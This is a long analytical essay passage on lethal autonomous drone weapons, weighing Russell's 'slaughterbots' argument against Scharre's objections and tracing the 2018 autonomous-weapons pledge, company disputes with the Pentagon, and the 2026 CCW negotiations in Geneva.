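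The 2021 UN report on Libya is weaker evidence of autonomous killing than campaigners have sometimes claimed. According to Russell, it describes Kargu drones in 2020 attacking retreating fighters, who were "hunted down and remotely engaged". That wording does not rule out a human operator. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, dates what was "probably" the first killing by autonomous drones to about two years before he wrote, when ten of them hit a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that such drones killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

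Ukraine and Russia have deployed millions of drones, and commanders attribute as much as 70 to 80% of casualties to them, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, reported in July 2026 that pilots still steer most small attack drones by radio or fibre-optic cable, and that AI takes over only for the last part of the flight. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield pressures will remove humans from targeting entirely.

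Scharre seems to have underestimated how soon autonomous weapons would be used. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that isolated uses were likely within five to ten years, but if the account of Bakhmut is right, one had already happened. He did say in the same interview that the pace of AI kept surprising him.

His actual objection has held up better. He doubted that governments would mass-produce small drones *as WMDs*, and no government is known to have done so. Choussat (2026) thinks the technology for an indiscriminate version is ready or very nearly ready, but grants that most countries have no motive to build one, because an army wants weapons that can tell the enemy from its own troops. Choussat expects the temptation to grow as costs fall, mainly for weaker states that want a deterrent or want to arm terrorist groups.

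But Russell's argument does not depend on a government having that intention. If an army buys 100,000 autonomous drones to fight other soldiers, it can also use them to attack civilians, who are much easier targets. On this view, the first assumption matters less than Scharre thought, because the danger comes from the number of drones, and armies have ordinary reasons to want many of them.

### Defences

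Scharre said something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the film's drones. He called the idea that people would be helpless a "farce" and said the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or hack small drones.

Russell had been more pessimistic a few weeks earlier. Crowder asked him whether he agreed with the executive in the film, who boasts that nothing can stop his product. Russell replied that the executive would of course say that, but added that he knew of no effective countermeasure himself. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time. Defensive swarms might work, but they would have to be in position almost everywhere an attacker might strike.

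The war in Ukraine has provided some evidence for each side. Nets now hang over miles of road and parts of some cities, a larger version of Scharre's chicken wire. Jamming has been the most important defence. Choussat writes that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. But jamming doesn't work against drones that aren't controlled by radio.

Even a loss rate of 75% would not be enough on its own to support Scharre's argument, because 250,000 of a million devices would still arrive. Defences would have to stop well over 99% to bring the deaths in the calculation down to the level of a conventional attack. The 75% rate also comes from armies that have had years to prepare, and a city in peacetime has no nets. Choussat argues that defenders can protect particular places but would struggle to cover a whole city, and that they would have to install most of the equipment before an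 attack.

Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and WMDs who wrote his study for a US Air Force research centre, was more hopeful. He cited a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market and pointed out that the public has hardly any protection against nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But he admitted that nobody knew how well many of the counter-drone systems would work against a swarm. He thought soldiers and crowds of civilians would be the easiest targets, so the systems seem most likely to protect people who are already harder to attack.

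### Terrorists

Scharre's last two objections have held up best. When he wrote his closing piece, an armed group had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones, and another had attacked a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea with three remote-controlled boats. He predicted more attacks of this kind, larger and more autonomous, but did not expect them to be large enough to justify the term WMD.

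The attackers in Syria used thirteen drones, far fewer than a million. They said they had destroyed a missile launcher, while the Russians said they had stopped every drone. Kallenborn found no independent evidence for the attackers' claim. He noted that ISIS had carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul, but he knew of no group that had built a true swarm, in which the drones share information and adjust to one another. He expected such groups to find building one technically hard.

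Russell's scenario doesn't need a swarm in that sense. Drones that each follow the same instructions, without communicating, would be clumsier but could still kill many people. Of Scharre's objections, autonomy most weakens the fourth, because it replaces the trained people a group would otherwise have to recruit and organise. According to World Economic Forum (2022), a small terrorist group can use only a small number of piloted weapons but a very large number of autonomous ones. Scharre himself said in 2025 that autonomy would end the need for one pilot per drone, and that cheap drones and software would help weaker forces more than strong ones. But someone still has to manufacture, move and maintain the drones.

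The third objection, about access, is therefore the important one, because a group that cannot make a million drones would have to get them from a state or a company. The World Economic Forum article argues that efforts to stop people from converting civilian drones are pointless if terrorists can buy a finished weapon, such as the Kargu, from its manufacturer. It also recommends designing piloted weapons so that a software change cannot make them autonomous. Choussat is more pessimistic about supply controls because ordinary consumer goods contain the parts.

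A commenter on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a discussion of Choussat's argument on the forum LessWrong, objected that a terrorist who wants to kill civilians at random has cheaper and simpler means. This is a good objection to Choussat, whose case that the technology is ready depends on the attacker not caring who dies. It is weaker against the film, in which the attackers pick out particular people. But a weapon that does this reliably is harder to build, so evidence that indiscriminate drones are nearly ready does not show that the film's drones are.

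### Whether the label fits

Kallenborn asked whether Russell was right to call drone swarms WMDs. Kallenborn cites a study that found 20 different definitions of the term within the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, which gives no way to classify a new one. Others go by the damage done, which would make a hijacked airliner flown into a building a WMD. The label matters legally because the treaties on the seabed and outer space, which ban certain placements of WMDs without defining them, would cover drone swarms if swarms qualified.

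Kallenborn found three reasons why people treat WMDs as a separate class: they can kill on a huge scale, they cannot spare civilians, and they kill by unusual means such as disease or radiation. Drone swarms meet the first criterion because an army can always add more drones. They don't meet the third, since they carry ordinary guns and explosives. If people choose the targets, he argued, a swarm is no worse at sparing civilians than any other long-range weapon. But an armed, fully autonomous swarm meets the second criterion, because in 2020 no machine could reliably tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle. He concluded that only armed, fully autonomous swarms are WMDs.

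On the podcast he added that using more drones makes errors worse. Even a tiny error rate produces many mistakes among 10,000 drones, and if one drone misidentifies a target and passes the error on to the others, all 10,000 may make the same mistake.

Kallenborn and Russell agree on the label for different reasons. Russell is most afraid of a weapon that selects its victims well, while Kallenborn's moral test depends on the weapon selecting them badly. The same weapon could raise both fears, since it might recognise a person's sex or apparent ethnicity but be unable to tell whether that person is a combatant. Kallenborn accepted that better technology might one day let autonomous swarms spare civilians, and they would then no longer be WMDs by his moral test. They would remain WMDs by Russell's test, because someone could still order a million of them to kill.

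Kallenborn and Choussat also disagree about what a government would gain from drone swarms. Kallenborn thought swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent, because an enemy with so many possible defences might not believe the threat. Choussat thinks they would suit weak states better than the alternatives, since chemical weapons are hard to spread over a whole city and biological weapons can infect the side that uses them. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because they had limited military use. If Choussat is right, that reason doesn't apply to swarms, and armies will still want them even if calling them WMDs strengthens the case for a ban.

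Scharre still ranks drones well below biological weapons. In 2025 he said that countries should agree on rules for autonomous weapons and swarms, but that these weapons were "not really the scary stuff". He was more worried about AI helping someone design a pathogen that could kill millions of people or more.

### A ban by size or by target

In December 2021 FLI released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, answered critics who had called the first film unrealistic by saying that armies had since used slaughterbots on the battlefield. The evidence from Libya does not support so strong a claim. The policy behind the sequel, a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, came from the International Committee of the Red Cross and was more specific than the 2015 letter.

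Scharre has moved partway towards this position. He told 80,000 Hours that a total ban was unrealistic because no major military power supported one, but that a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons was worth exploring. He argued that armies need autonomy less against people than against fast-moving or heavily defended equipment, though he granted that jamming in Ukraine weakens this point. He also said that soldiers can abandon a tank if a machine is targeting tanks, but "you can't stop being a person" if it is targeting people.

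The group that met at Tegmark's house in 2019 focused on the size of the same weapons. A minimum weight and payload fits the argument about WMDs closely, because it would rule out small devices that someone could pack into a container by the million and still allow large ones that nobody could launch in such numbers. Russell told Crowder in 2017 that a treaty might exempt submarine warfare and aerial combat for much the same reason.

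Russell writes in Issues in Science and Technology that the group's model, the St Petersburg Declaration, began with a Russian musket ball designed to explode after entering its victim. Russia's own diplomats feared an arms race and called a conference to ban it. The declaration covers only explosive projectiles under 400 grams, a limit that would leave the Kargu-2 legal today because its warhead is about three times as heavy. A limit high enough to ban the Kargu-2 would also ban many of the drones that armies now want to automate, and the major powers would have less reason to accept the deal.

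Russell also worried that a size limit would lose the "moral simplicity" of the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Those treaties apply to weapons of any size, but the proposed limit would still allow machines above a certain weight to decide whom to kill.

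## The 2018 pledge, and what signatories and governments did next

The 2018 pledge has the moral simplicity that Russell found lacking in a size limit. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) hold that people should never hand a machine of any size "the decision to take a human life". They also promise to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, a promise the 2015 letter did not contain.

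### What the signatories promised

Tegmark announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at the IJCAI conference in Stockholm. By then, more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed it, Conn reported for FLI in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018). The organisations included Google DeepMind, University College London and Gariepy's company, Clearpath Robotics. Hassabis, Musk, Russell, Bengio and Walsh signed as individuals.

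By August 2026 FLI counted 5,218 signatures on the pledge, about 15% of the number on the 2015 letter. People may be more willing to ask governments for a ban than to commit themselves, or fewer people may have heard of the pledge than of the letter.

The signatories presented their promise as a stopgap. They called for "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against the weapons, and wrote that because these were absent, they would hold themselves to a high standard. They didn't say whether the promise would lapse if governments agreed on a treaty that allowed some of the weapons.

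The pledge replaces the letter's troublesome word "offensive" with "lethal", which Conn took to mean killing a person. By that definition, a system that only shoots down missiles is exempt, but a sentry gun that fires at people without approval is covered, even if it guards a border. A drone that attacks tanks is still a hard case because it aims at the vehicle but kills the crew.

Other military AI remains permitted by design, including remotely piloted drones and software that recommends targets for a person to approve. Russell had complained to Crowder in 2017 that people wrongly thought the campaign aimed to ban AI in the military. He did not object to armies using AI to analyse intelligence, plan logistics or run missile defences.

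The word "support" in the pledge is vague. A researcher whose published vision algorithm is used in a drone could claim to have kept the promise, and so could a company that rents computing power to an arms manufacturer. The pledge also provides for no monitoring or penalties, so compliance depends on signatories' consciences and concern for their reputations.

Signatories seem to have had different objections, judging by the reasons they gave in *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018). One wanted armies to show restraint until people deeply understood how the technology could fail, an objection that better engineering might remove. The robotics council of the Brazilian Computer Society wanted killer robots "completely banned from our planet". Lucid, an AI company, went further than the pledge and said it would not allow any of its AI to be used for weaponry. Because their reasons differed,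 the signatories might disagree about a more reliable weapon.

### "As disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons"

The signatories wrote that lethal autonomous weapons have "characteristics quite different from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons". On the day he announced the pledge, Tegmark called autonomous weapons "as disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons" and said the world should treat them "in the same way".

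These statements are less contradictory than they sound, because two weapons can be equally disgusting and still work very differently. The signatories mentioned the difference to make the point that a single group could easily start an arms race, which the world lacks the technical tools and institutions to manage. That is a reason to act early, which Tegmark also wanted.

Tegmark's phrase "the same way" is ambiguous. If he meant that governments should outlaw the weapons and make them taboo, he agreed with the pledge, which gives high priority to "stigmatizing and preventing" an arms race. The BWC also depends heavily on stigma because it has no inspectors. But if he meant that the methods used against biological weapons would be enough, the pledge conflicts with his view, because its signatories thought the necessary tools did not exist yet.

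The signatories warned that autonomous weapons remove "the risk, attributability, and difficulty" of killing. The same effects give an army reason to want them, whereas the American armed services had little use for biological weapons.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still distinguishes autonomous weapons from nuclear weapons. Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at FLI, told NPR in November 2026 that autonomous weapons are more accessible, and that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even make some of them. This makes a ban more urgent but also harder to enforce.

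### Testing the professional norm

A few months before the pledge, dozens of AI and robotics experts boycotted KAIST, a South Korean research university, over its reported work with a defence firm on software for "AI-based" missiles. The university denied working on killer robots and promised to do no research on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control", according to *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (Meyer, 2018).

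The boycott is good evidence that professional disapproval can work, at least on a university, which depends on outside collaborators much more than an arms company does. KAIST's promise also allowed it to keep working with the defence industry, since nobody has settled what meaningful human control requires.

The 2015 signatories claimed that most AI researchers don't want to build AI weapons, but offered no survey to support this. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a survey of 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The respondents were overwhelmingly against researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but less opposed to work on other military uses of AI, particularly logistics.

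This survey is better evidence than a list of signatures because people who disagreed could say so. But the researchers answered in 2019, before the full-scale war in Ukraine, and most of those invited did not reply. A war could also change researchers' minds, as the First World War did with chemists.

Google is a harder test than KAIST because it has a lot of money at stake and one of its divisions, DeepMind, signed the pledge. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed an internal letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Nine months later Google dropped its rule against weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that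 democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

Dropping the rule did not in itself break the pledge. Google had ruled out weapons in general, and the pledge covers only those that kill without a human decision, so Hassabis could support the change and still refuse to work on autonomous weapons. But employees lost a rule they could hold the company to. DeepMind and some of its staff still have their promise in place, but there is no agreed way to tell whether work elsewhere in Google counts as "support".

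### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most direct test of a company's limits came in February 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic was supplying the department but did not allow it to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

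Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. This is close to the position of the signatory who wanted restraint until people understood the technology's failures. It differs from the pledge's principle that a machine should never decide to kill, which would rule out reliable weapons too.

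The government responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the same two limits.

On the day of the deadline, Tegmark said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that nobody's safety or rights should depend on one company's "internal policy". He wanted lawmakers to turn the limits into law. In 2018 he had praised AI leaders for "implementing a policy that politicians have thus far failed to put into effect", but his position was consistent because the pledge had also asked for laws. The events at Google and Anthropic had since shown that a company can abandon its own rules and that a government can punish a company for keeping them. Even a company that keeps its rules can withhold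 only its own products, and the customer may find another supplier.

### The road to the 2026 conference

Russell told Crowder in December 2017 that the odds of a treaty banning autonomous weapons within the next decade were "less than 50/50". He thought governments might manage something weaker, such as an informal moratorium in which other countries adopted rules like the Pentagon's 2012 directive, or an agreement to notify each other of new weapons.

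He also named Russia as the country most likely to obstruct the talks. Russian delegates said they worried that a treaty would interfere with peaceful uses of AI. Russell called this "kind of nonsense", because the Biological Weapons Convention had not stopped anyone from doing biology for the benefit of humanity.

In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a binding treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so the wording let countries work on the content while they disagreed about its legal force. The Dutch chair produced a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries supported using it to start negotiations, according to Automated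 Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

On 5 September 2026, the experts ended their last session before the conference. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Magnus Løvold, who covers disarmament for the advocacy group Lex International, called the experts' report "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), and said Russia and the United States had chipped away at it. The day before the session ended, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that American and Russian opposition had already made diplomats doubt that the group would agree on international rules.

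### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set the end of that year as the deadline for starting negotiations. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that he asked delegates in a video message to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

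Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch those negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Midweek, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is about three-quarters of the CCW's 128 members, if all 98 belong to it. Pakistan told the conference that the decision before it "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

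Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued the talks informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks, on voluntary guidelines. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Opposition therefore extended beyond the two countries that campaigners blamed most, and included several American allies.

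Løvold followed the proposed mandate as it shrank:

| Stage | What states would commit to |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with every operative part in brackets and weaker alternatives beside it |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
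| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Russia also reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that had wanted a treaty, including Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria, softened their positions in the last hours for fear of leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The experts will report back in 2028, and countries have yet to decide whether the instrument will be binding.

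Losing the reference to prohibitions was probably more serious than losing the word "negotiate", because the experts can now fulfil their mandate with a document that forbids nothing. Even if the conference had agreed to negotiate a protocol, adopting it would still have required consensus, so Russia or the United States could have blocked it at the end.

Tegmark called the result an "empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years" and complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed a "significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler reproduced. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. *States agree to UN talks aiming to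 regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a diplomat who said that the military powers had put up many obstacles but that a protocol "at least" remained possible.

The decade in Russell's forecast ends in December 2027, before the experts are due to report, so the CCW is very unlikely to produce a ban in time to prove the forecast too pessimistic. The informal moratorium he hoped for has not happened either. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference.

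### Going around the veto

Supporters of a treaty could try the UN General Assembly, where two-thirds of the members can adopt a decision over the objections of the rest. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, asking the secretary-general to collect countries' views, and a second in 2024, asking for formal consultations. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 countries supported the 2026 resolution. These resolutions do not ban anything, and voting for one is much easier than giving up a weapon, so the 163 votes are weak evidence of how many countries would join a strict treaty.

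Løvold concluded that countries serious about protecting people from AI weapons would now have to act outside the CCW. Governments had done this in the 1990s, when they negotiated the landmine treaty separately because they were dissatisfied with the CCW's weaker rules on mines.

Before the conference, researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, had described the drawbacks of such a move. A new forum might face the same political divisions, and an agreement that the large military powers did not join would have limited effect. They also valued the CCW as one of the few places where major powers still discuss arms control. But a wider forum could take up human rights and the risk of accidental escalation, which the CCW tends to leave out because it focuses on the laws of war.

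Whether willing countries should make a treaty without Russia and the United States depends on how a ban is supposed to work. If it works mainly through stigma, as Walsh argued in 2015, such a treaty could still do some good, and waiting for those two countries only delays it. Russell argued that a ban works by stopping mass production, which would require the countries that make the weapons to take part, and several of them spent the week in Geneva resisting binding rules.
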